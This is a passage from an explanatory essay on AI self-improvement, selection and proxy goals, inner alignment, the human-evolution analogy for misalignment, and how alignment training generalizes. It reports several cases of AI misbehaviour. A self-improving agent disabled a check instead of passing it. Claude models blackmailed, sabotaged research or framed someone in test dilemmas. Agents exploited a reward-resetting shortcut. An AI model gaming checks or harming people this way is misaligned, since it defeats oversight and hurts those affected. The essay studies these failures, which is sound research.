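The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any differences smaller than that, which the models rarely did. The tasks provide a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

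AI companies already use agents in this role. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, said in November 2026 that agents control part of the company's computing budget and run their own experiments for the next Gemini. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has not disclosed the size of that part, and that Kavukcuoglu also said full recursive self-improvement is still far away. Days later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that he had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's progress. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he also credited it for the faster pace of releases.

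The two statements are compatible if "recursive self-improvement" covers any help that AI gives in building its successor. In that sense, it is already happening, and has been at least since AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But Kavukcuoglu's account does not separate the agents' contribution from that of more computing power or more staff, so it provides little evidence about how fast the improvements compound.

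### Whether the gains compound

A rising score does not show that a system is getting better at improving itself. In any search that keeps its best result, the best score can rise but never fall, even if the search method stays the same. Showing that the improver itself has improved requires a comparison like the one in the Hyperagents experiment, which freezes an early and a late version of the improver and gives both the same starting agent, the same new task and the same amount of computation. The late version is the better improver if it produces a larger gain.

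Even that would not mean that progress accelerates. Suppose one round of improvement brings a gain g, and each later round brings r times the gain of the round before. The total is then

g(1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = g / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

If each round's gain is r times the previous one, the total gain over all rounds is twice the first gain when r = 0.5 and ten times the first gain when r = 0.9. The total grows without limit only if r is at least 1. An improver that gets better raises r, while remaining improvements that get harder to find lower it. Performance can therefore level off even as the improver gets better, and it can keep rising with a fixed improver if the problem is easy.

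By this standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine shows that letting better agents make the edits helps, since progress slowed sooner when the original agent made them all. It does not show that each round brought a larger gain than the last. Hyperagents provide better evidence that the improver itself got better, but its early advantage did not last. When Zhang and colleagues let both the evolved and the original agents keep editing their own improvers for 200 rounds of mathematics grading, the evolved agents reached 0.640 and the original ones 0.610, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues also write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

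One likely reason is that many of these improvements can be made only once. An agent with no memory gains a lot from getting one, but adding a second helps much less. A frozen language model also limits what any scaffold can achieve. The strongest form of compounding would have to include the model, as the work at Google DeepMind does, but the necessary measurements from that work are not public.

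A system can also be called self-improving when people make most of the improvements. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can propose changes to its own prompts, tools and procedures. A fixed program accepts a change only if scores fall by no more than a small margin and costs rise by no more than half. In six days and for about $180, the system beat published results on four open problems in quantum information. But its only attempt to adopt a set of working rules it had written for itself failed the cost test. Ganesan reports that his own changes to the system were decisive for several of the results.

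TasteVal's three-month doubling time looks more like acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn put it into an existing forecasting model, the estimated probability that better choice of experiments alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend will continue and that it applies to research on thousands of chips as well as on one. The trend also spans successive models that people released, each with more computing power and new training methods. It shows that models are getting better at choosing experiments, but not that this skill produced the next model.

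Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. AI systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". They list the quality of feedback among the main constraints, along with changes that interfere with each other and a lack of independent testing.

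Self-improving programs have long depended on people for feedback. Ren and colleagues report that the success of EURISKO, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, depended heavily on a human user who discarded the bad ones. Automatic tests have since taken over much of that work, but people still choose the tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and Organon all keep the final scoring out of the agents' reach. This precaution is justified because, in a side experiment, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents disabled a check instead of passing it. However, a system with a fixed score can only get better at what people have managed to measure. Letting it revise its own score would remove that limit, but then nobody could tell from a rising score whether the system had improved or had lowered the standard.

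## Why selection for a result does not fix a system's goals

Even a fixed score that nobody can tamper with does not fully determine a system's goals, because it measures only what the system does in tests. Two systems with different goals can behave identically in every test and so get the same score. A goal here means a state of the world that a system represents internally and adjusts its behaviour to reach. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) describes goal-seeking in animals similarly.

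### The Price equation

The most general statement of what selection does is an equation by George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a parent's value for some trait, such as height, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z from parents to offspring. The parent's relative fitness, w, is its offspring's share of the new generation divided by its own share of the old one, so w averages 1. Δz is the average z of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own z, and E means the average over all parents.

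The proof starts with the offspring's average, which is E(w(z + Δz)) because each parent contributes offspring in proportion to w. Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Since E(w) = 1, the first two terms equal E(wz) − E(w)E(z), the covariance of w and z.

The covariance is the effect of selection. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring, and it equals the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. If all parents have the same value of the trait, the variance is zero and selection can't change the trait, however useful or harmful it is. The other term is the effect of transmission, which matters when offspring differ systematically from their parents, for example because mutation tends to damage the trait.

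So selection makes a trait more common if the trait is correlated with fitness, unless transmission works against it. The trait need not cause the fitness, because a useless feature also spreads if its carriers happen to share a useful one. As Gardner stresses, the equation is an identity that follows from definitions, not a prediction. It uses the fitness that parents had in the conditions where they lived, so it doesn't show how the same trait will perform elsewhere.

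### Red berries

Suppose a population of animals lives where red berries are nearly always nutritious. Some seek red berries. Others test each berry and eat only the nutritious ones. Their survival depends more directly on nutrition than on color, but testing takes time. Red-berry seekers have a fitness of 0.98 and testers 0.95.

Let z be 1 for a seeker and 0 for a tester, so that the average of z is the seekers' share of the population, p. If offspring always inherit their parent's goal, the transmission term is zero and the change in one generation is

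Δp = p(1 − p)(0.98 − 0.95) / average fitness

When the population is half seekers and half testers, this is 0.25 × 0.03 / 0.965 ≈ 0.0078, so the seekers' share rises from 50% to 50.8%. Mutation could reverse this increase. If 4% of seekers' offspring became testers, the transmission term would be −0.020, and the testers' share would grow even though they are less fit.

Without mutation, the ratio of seekers to testers grows by a factor of 0.98/0.95 ≈ 1.032 in each generation. To go from 1% of the population to 99%, that ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. This takes

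ln 9,801 / ln(0.98/0.95) ≈ 296 generations

Seeking red berries is a proxy goal, meaning that it correlated with high fitness during selection but was not what was being selected for. It emerged instead of the goal of fitness itself because it was easier to pursue.

Suppose that most red berries become inedible, so that seekers score 0.20, while testers find other berries and still score 0.95. Selection would then favor the testers, raising them from 1% to 99% of the population in about six generations, but only if the population can survive an average fitness of about 0.21 and still contains some testers. In a population of 50, 1% is less than one animal, so the testers would probably have died out already. An AI developer who stops a search and gives every customer a copy of the best candidate has the same problem, because all the copies have the same goal and there are no alternatives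 left to select.

Selection could have favoured testing from the start if the original environment had included bad red berries. If a fraction f of the animals had lived in places where seekers scored 0.20, seekers would have averaged 0.98 − 0.78f, which falls below 0.95 once f exceeds 1 in 26. A few of the right test cases can therefore change which goal selection favours, but someone has to know which ones to include.

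Some differences between goals have no effect on fitness. A third kind of animal might want nutrition and have learned that red is a sign of it. In the original environment, it would eat the same berries as a seeker and also score 0.98. The covariance between fitness and the difference in goals would be zero, so which of the two spreads would depend only on chance. After the change, both would eat bad berries at first, but the third animal could learn a new sign while the seeker would keep eating them. Further selection in the original environment would never have favoured the third animal, and if its ability to learn had reduced its fitness at all, selection would have removed it.

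| What the animal pursues | Fitness while red berries are good | Fitness after they go bad |
|---|---|---|
| Red berries | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Nutrition, found by testing each berry | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nutrition, with red as a learned sign | 0.98 | 0.20, until it learns a new sign |

### Do organisms pursue fitness?

Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argue in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Past selection built an animal's mechanisms, and those mechanisms, together with its present surroundings, produce its behaviour. Fitness plays no part in producing that behaviour. Some of the mechanisms do work by seeking goals, but only immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting an infant.

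Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the difference with a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks people maximize fitness would ask how the salt helps Susan reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism matched the body's need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene. The answer to their question could explain her behaviour even if the salt now harms her.

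In an earlier paper, Tooby and Cosmides trace the opposing view to a confusion between natural selection and goal-seeking in an animal's brain. Both involve feedback, so people can easily mistake evolution's "goal" for the animal's own. They quote the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who suggested that the varied social systems within a species could all follow from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". They reply that animals behave adaptively today only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to the mechanisms behind their behavior.

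They go too far in also claiming that a goal like maximizing fitness is probably impossible to build into any computational system. No animal can observe how many descendants an action will leave before it acts, but a programmer controls much more of a simulated world. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a programmer can define a fixed reward in simulation that always agrees with an agent's ability to survive and copy its genes. Animals have no such goal, apparently because other goals were easier to evolve.

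In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), the biologist Alan Grafen defends a more careful form of the opposing view. He argues that population genetics describes the mechanical process, while the mathematics of optimization describes the appearance of design that results. Proving precise links between the two would justify biologists in analysing an animal as if it were an agent maximizing something. His argument does not require the animal to have any such aim in mind.

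Most biologists who study behaviour work this way. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, call it an "incredibly useful approximation" that organisms appear as if designed to maximize their inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own. An act that costs the individual c offspring and gives a relative b extra ones raises inclusive fitness if

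b × r > c

where r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have r = 1/2, so giving up one offspring pays if it brings a sibling more than two. Wild and West analyse an animal that has a "change of heart" about leaving home, but say that such language is only a device. They are also defending inclusive fitness against a rival measure proposed by Fromhage and colleagues, so biologists do not fully agree even on which quantity animals appear to maximize.

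In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte (2014) examine whether Grafen's mathematics supports the approximation. They conclude that his links between selection and optimality are real but do not show that selection produces organisms that maximize fitness. Showing this would require assuming that good designs are among the available variants and that genetics does not prevent the best of them from taking over. Grafen's links hold even if both assumptions are false.

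In one of their examples, the fittest animals carry two different versions of a gene, one from each parent. When two such animals mate, on average only half of their offspring also carry both versions, so selection can never make the best type universal. Grafen's links still hold in this case. They add that even if every individual does maximize its own fitness, the population's average fitness may be lower than it could be, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

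Okasha reaches the same conclusion about the theory as a whole in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), writing that "adaptationism in biology must ultimately be justified on empirical rather than theoretical grounds" (quoted in Robert Wilson's review of the book). Grafen has partly conceded the point. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that nobody can establish the maximization of inclusive fitness in a fully general model, but defend the idea as a framework for organizing research.

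The two sides mostly answer different questions. Treating animals as maximizers predicts their behavior well in conditions like those in which they evolved, where an animal that seeks red berries acts much like one that wants nutrition. Outside those conditions the predictions differ, and the animal's behavior depends on the mechanism it actually has. Predicting how a selected system will behave in new conditions therefore requires the kind of account that Tooby and Cosmides give. Whether human evolution is a good guide to trained AI is a separate dispute.

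### Experiments that evolved the goals

Computer scientists can let goals evolve and then inspect them directly. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) did this in a simulated world where creatures had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One rated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned from experience to favour those that raised the rating. The inherited ratings could mutate, and *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) notes that this allowed them to improve over the generations. Populations that both evolved and learned survived better than those that did only one.

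This showed that selection can produce a useful inner standard of success without anyone writing it, but not how the best inner standard relates to fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, addressed that question by defining an optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness across a range of environments. They then searched for it in two small worlds.

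In the first, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one lifetime to the next. The agent's fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry, and eating prevented hunger for only one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

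The agent learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation and corrects it after every step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned different values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This was the best of them:

| Agent's state | Fitness gained per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
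| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent gets more reward under this function if it is not also thirsty, although thirst does not itself reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included such a penalty for thirst. The penalty worked best at 0.04. When it was much larger, the agents avoided thirst but ate too seldom.

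The other world had two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, however, no food appeared until halfway through a life of 20,000 steps, so agents could gain no fitness during the first half. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger slightly less when the agent was beside a half-open box. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives learning to open boxes and ate at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

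In both worlds the best inner reward differed from fitness because the learner was limited. Given unlimited experience, Q-learning finds the behaviour that earns the most reward, so rewarding food alone should eventually have taught an agent to drink. But drinking helps only after the agent has walked to the food, so the agent has to learn its value by working backwards from meals. With a reward for relieving thirst, the agent gets feedback as soon as it drinks. The best reward therefore depends on how the agent learns and how long it lives, as well as on the result being selected for.

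This is a stronger result than the berry example, where the proxy worked better because the real thing was hard to detect. Singh and colleagues' agents would have done worse even with a perfect, readily available signal of fitness. However, the researchers tested every reward function on a short list instead of evolving one, and they chose a list in which rewards could depend on thirst. The experiment therefore shows which of those rewards work best, but not that evolution would find them. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* also points out that in nature, the rewards individuals respond to keep evolving, with no clear point at which they would settle.

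### Searched drives in new conditions

None of these experiments tested what evolved rewards do in conditions that the search never included. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did so with agents in small grid worlds that had to use keys and doors. The agents had four needs, which they satisfied by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need started at 0.5, and at each step the agent received the task's own reward plus an inner reward equal to the fall in

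total drive = Σ weight × need²

Metoyer searched over twelve numbers, which set the weights and how fast each need was relieved and returned. The evolutionary method CMA-ES and a random search each tried 120 sets of drives. Each method's best set then went through further tests. The scores below are success rates averaged over all of training, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher.

| Task | Task reward alone | With drives from random search | With drives from CMA-ES |
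|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, used in the search | 0.286 | 0.867 | 0.837 |
| UnlockPickup, used in the search | 0.003 | 0.294 | 0.349 |
| KeyCorridor, new | 0.004 | 0.298 | 0.457 |

The two sets of drives are quite different. The CMA-ES set gives a large weight to picking things up, while the random-search set gives that almost no weight and slightly discourages dropping things. Yet Metoyer found no significant difference between their results on the tasks used in the search. On the new task, the CMA-ES set was clearly better. As in the berry example, but here in a real search, two different sets of goals did about equally well during selection and then diverged.

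Both sets still helped on the new task, so searched goals can carry over to related problems. A hand-written reward based only on the key and the locked door scored 0.768 there, well above either set. Metoyer's untested explanation is that the CMA-ES drives reward opening only the first door, whatever its kind, so an agent could use up that reward before it reached the door that mattered. Rewarding the first door was enough for the tasks in the search, but KeyCorridor has several doors.

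The drives failed when Metoyer added a free action to DoorKey that reset all four needs to zero. The weights in the CMA-ES set add up to 2.56, so resetting at the start gives a reward of 2.56 × 0.5² = 0.64, the most these drives can give in an entire episode. With the reset action, the average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, which was lower than with training on the task reward alone. But these agents collected slightly more reward from their drives, averaging 0.637 per episode compared with 0.592 for agents that could not reset.

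Late in training, the agents pressed the reset button on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among seven actions at random. The first press probably used up most of the inner reward, leaving little to guide the agent towards the key and the door. Metoyer concludes that "A selection environment can only select against failures it contains." The result comes from one set of drives on one task, and the reset was unusually easy to use. But the search could not have protected against this failure, because no candidate had ever had the chance to press reset.

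### The objective of the search and the objective of the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) names the two levels of optimization in these examples. The base optimizer is the search that produces a system, such as evolution or gradient descent, and its objective is the score. If the resulting system also searches, comparing possible plans by some standard of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "within"), and its standard is the mesa-objective. The paper calls the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base optimizer's objective "inner alignment". Choosing a better score does not solve this problem by itself, because even a perfect score does not determine which mesa-objective the search will find.

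The distinction applies only if the system has an objective. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a system does not become an optimizer just because its behaviour maximizes something. The eight-entry table that predicted the repeating sequence got the highest possible score, but it contained nothing that represented success or compared alternatives. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Metoyer, the system was certain to have an objective, because the researchers built in a learner that seeks reward and searched only for the reward. A search over whole programs or network weights may produce a system that has none.

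Suppose one animal bites whatever red thing is in front of it, and another remembers where red bushes grow and plans a route to them. If the bushes are always close by, the two animals eat equally well. Only the second has an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Putting a fence across the usual path would reveal the difference, because only the planner would look for a way round. The planner is also more worrying if its objective is wrong, because it can find new ways to pursue that objective, whereas the first animal can only bite the wrong things.

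Whether a search produces planners depends on the tasks and on what the search can build. In a small, predictable world, a few fixed rules are enough, and planning wastes time. More varied situations require more rules. A table covering three yes-or-no facts needs 8 entries, while one covering 30 needs about a billion. A search limited to programs of moderate size then has to find something more compact. That could be a procedure that works out the consequences of actions and picks the best, but it could also be a set of good general habits. Success on varied tasks is therefore evidence that a system has an objective, but not proof.

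A system can also have goals in some respects and not in others. Okasha holds that one can treat an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they serve a single overall goal. Some plants lack this unity because genes in their mitochondria make the plant's male parts sterile, which helps those genes spread but doesn't benefit the plant as a whole. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, and that people with conflicting motives still count as agents. His point also applies to trained and evolved programs. It may be more useful to ask which of a program's behaviours a goal explains than whether the program has a goal.

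Describing a system by its goals can be useful even when its internal workings are unclear. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, note that such explanations are often shorter than a full account of the mechanism and can suggest how it might work. A selected system's scores, however, fit many possible goals as well as they fit the natural guess, which is that the system pursues what it was selected for. To choose between these goals, researchers have to test the system in conditions where the goals would lead to different behaviour, or examine its internal workings.

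## Whether human evolution is evidence about trained AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat human evolution as a warning about AI. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced people who want sex, good food and status. Modern life differs greatly from the conditions in which those goals evolved, and people now use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to be helpful will likewise produce a system that wants something else, and that the difference will grow as the system becomes more capable.

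### The contraception argument

In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why natural selection did not produce agents that cared only about spreading their genes. Such agents would not bother with sex that involved birth control. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) quotes a passage in which Soares gives part of the answer. Apes could not reason about genetic fitness, so hunger and sexual desire had to guide them. Humans later became able to reason about it, but they kept the old desires and invented condoms.

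Technology widens the gap between evolved desires and their original effect. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat well but now leads them to eat junk food. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that a small difference during training "turned into a big difference when we had a technological upgrade".

*A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, answers the objection that many people do want children by pointing out that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks have to pay donors, and in the most industrialized regions births per woman have fallen from three or four in 1950 to two or fewer. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecules and prevents every illness. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that parents care about their children and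 not about their genes. An AI that cared about "friendliness" in the same way might eventually find a substitute for it that no human would want.

The DNA treatment is a prediction about what parents would do, so it is weaker evidence than how people behave today. But that behaviour is enough to show that a search can produce a mind that understands what it was selected for and does not pursue it.

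### Learning within a lifetime

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that natural selection trained people's behaviour only indirectly, whereas AI developers train the model itself. Natural selection shaped a brain with built-in rewards, and the brain then learned for itself. In a 20-year generation, natural selection makes one update, while a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion.

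Pope therefore denies that people were trained in one environment and then used in another. Someone born today learns from scratch in a world that already contains condoms and cheap sugar. In his terms, ancient and modern humans are different training runs on different data, so he would expect them to behave differently. This differs from the case of an AI model that has finished training and then receives an unfamiliar request.

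He explains the rapid growth of human abilities in a similar way. The "sharp left turn" in his title is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly jump and its good behaviour fails to keep up. He argues that for most of the history of life, whatever an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned, and even if only one part in 10,000 survived, knowledge would have accumulated about 100,000 times faster than through genes. AI developers do not waste learning on that scale, so he sees no comparable gain left for them to make.

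*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of this evolutionary history misleading. Another reply, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, criticizes Pope's conclusion that nobody should cite evolution once its mechanism is understood and known to be absent from AI. It points out that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. That is a fair criticism of Pope's general rule, but he doesn't need the rule, because an outcome is at best weak evidence about AI if its cause is missing from AI training.

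A better reply is that natural selection set what people find rewarding, and those rewards now lead new generations to behave in ways that leave fewer descendants. Similarly, an AI that keeps learning after its release could learn behavior its developers didn't intend if they chose its rewards for earlier conditions. Pope's distinction is more reassuring about models whose weights stay fixed during use.

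### The size of the genome

Natural selection also had to work through the genome, which holds very little information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight in a model directly. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

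Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, but they think it makes AI more dangerous. A genome is too small to specify every situation in which lying helps, so it was simpler for evolution to make people look honest by making them care about honesty. A large neural network can store a vast number of separate patterns for what to say in different situations, so it can seem friendly without caring about anyone.

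*Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that empathy may have begun as a similar shortcut. Our ancestors had to predict one another, and each could use their own brain as a model of the others'. A language model learns to predict people without having a brain like theirs. It can imitate a friend without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

This account is plausible, but it rests on guesses about human evolution, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. It also weakens the contraception argument. If people's values depended so heavily on a small genome and tribal life, then neither their honesty nor their use of condoms is much evidence about systems trained differently. The remaining claim is that gradient descent tends to produce many narrow habits, and researchers can test this on actual models.

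A language model's larger store of information could also help developers shape its behaviour. The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, written in reply to the book, points out that genes contain no concept of genetic fitness, whereas a language model can explain that concept and what its developers want. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors pursue an idea that none of them had. Developers can at least try to connect a model's behaviour to ideas it already has, although the essay accepts that a model can understand what its developers want without adopting those goals.

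The essay compares AI training to breeding, since breeders choose both the animals' surroundings and the behaviour they reward. Dogs have lived with people for about ten thousand years. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and human faces trigger a strong response in their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. But the essay also imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with ideal owners who play with them more, so breeding could still produce a proxy goal that leaves people out.

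### Human numbers as a measure of success

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts the comparison with evolution but considers the outcome a success. Scored by the number of copies of their genes, humans do more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. Human extinction, the feared outcome of AI, would score zero. Cannell argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other intelligent species that died out.

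The absence of ruins is weak evidence because, as a commenter on the essay suggested, intelligence may be so rare that no other species on Earth ever had the chance to fail. Cannell acknowledges that an observation selection effect applies to our own ancestors.

Critics in the comments objected that selection favours genes whose share of the population increases, which can conflict with maximizing the number of copies of a gene. Suppose that a share p of a population carries a gene. Each animal without the gene leaves 1.2 − 0.4p surviving offspring, and each carrier leaves 10% more. The gene helps its carriers, but all animals leave fewer offspring as it spreads.

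| Share with the gene | Offspring of an animal without it | Offspring of a carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 0% | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Nearly 100% | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The gene spreads from 1% to 99% of the population in about 96 generations, because carriers always reproduce more successfully than the other animals alive at the time. By then the population is shrinking by about 12% per generation. Selection therefore favours reproducing more successfully than others, not a large population as such, and someone who ignores an easy chance to donate sperm is passing up that relative advantage.

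Cannell replied that the exact measure doesn't matter, since humans have done well by any reasonable one. If so, human evolution is so far a counterexample to the claim that imperfect goals always lead to complete failure. One commenter distinguished this from the weaker claim that a trained system's goals need not match what it was trained for, which human evolution does support.

It may not remain one. Another commenter noted that the world's fertility rate, at 2.3 children per woman, was still above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, and that groups who want more children will make up a growing share of the population. Selection could therefore correct the effect of contraception, but only over many generations, and technology may change people's options much faster. Cannell hopes that humanity will eventually move beyond biology. His critics saw this as proof of their point, while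 he answered that future events cannot count as evidence yet. He is right, but by the same reasoning he cannot treat today's population as the final result.

### What selection favoured

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that fitness was never the target of natural selection. He imagines a breeder who wants paler moths and starts with 36 light moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones. The breeder breeds all the light moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The light version of the colour gene rises from 60% to 67.5% of all copies, and each light copy leaves on average 1.38 times as many copies as each dark one. This difference in fitness measures how strongly the breeder favoured light moths, but the breeder was selecting for colour.

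In nature, the trait that selection favours can change. Factory soot once made dark moths harder for birds to see in English cities, so dark moths became common. Light moths returned when the air became cleaner.

Sotala notes that selection gave people several motives, including desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and that people still have all of these. People also limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, through infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, had smaller families than farmers. In Sotala's view, people still weigh children against their other desires much as they always did. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI would also keep the goals it was trained for, especially as developers can keep their standard constant.

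But the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe can arise even when motives persist. An animal that seeks red berries starves after the berries go bad because it still seeks them. General motives such as curiosity, compassion and fear of death can also lead to new actions. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, yet people with the same motives as their ancestors eradicated smallpox. An AI could likewise keep its goals and still behave very differently once it had more options.

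Sotala's moth example also differs from nature because the breeder chooses a colour, and high fitness follows from his choice. In a sooty city, dark moths spread because their colour helps them survive, so the same standard, survival, explains why selection favoured different colours at different times. Sotala's argument is more useful against the idea that behaviour in new conditions will have almost nothing in common with what selection favoured, since most people still care for their children, even if they have fewer of them.

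### When an outer loop builds the learner

Some of these objections lose force if AI is itself the product of an evolutionary search. Pope lists what developers would have to do to repeat evolution's failure:

- build an inner learner whose own rewards leave out human values;
- give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process;
- let it run without supervision.

He thought this would be dangerously foolish, and doubted that even a difference of several orders of magnitude was practical.

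A search for learning systems can resemble the first two conditions. In RLDiscover, each candidate practised for many thousands of steps before the outer loop scored it. The next candidates inherited the code but not what the agents had learned, so the search shaped their behaviour through a narrow channel, much like a genome. However, the difference between the inner and outer loops was far less than a billionfold, and the tasks were small.

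Pope's point about separate training runs is also less reassuring here. When Metoyer added a button that reset an agent's evolved drives, new agents learned from scratch with the button present. They still did badly, because the search had already fixed their inner rewards. Humans are very similar, since each generation learns afresh but inherits its rewards from earlier generations.

An outer loop does not always create this problem. If it only tunes the number of layers or the step size, people are still designing the learner, as Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Agents that rewrite their own tools and prompts around a frozen language model get most of their dispositions from the model's ordinary training. The comparison with human evolution is closest when a search chooses the rewards or the learning rule and the resulting system then learns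 on its own for a long time.

Developers would still have advantages that natural selection lacked. They can inspect a candidate, stop the search, add a test for a failure they have found, and start again from a model that can already use human language. These advantages disappear if the search is too fast or too large for anyone to use them.

### How alignment training generalizes

Researchers can now study directly whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which Claude 4 models, acting as agents, sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Almost all their training against harmful behaviour had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, and it did not carry over well to work in which the models could act by themselves.

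Kutasov and colleagues further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. Some showed an AI behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test. In others, the AI also explained its ethical reasons. In a very different set, a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
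| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on similar dilemmas and gave the best overall result on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before the training, Claude Sonnet 4 itself had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

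By contrast, training on cases like the test could hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on cases like the test.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models to predict documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The result is evidence that learning to predict text can affect a model's own conduct, whereas the comparison with predicting drunk people suggests that the two are entirely separate. But better conduct does not prove that the model cares about people.

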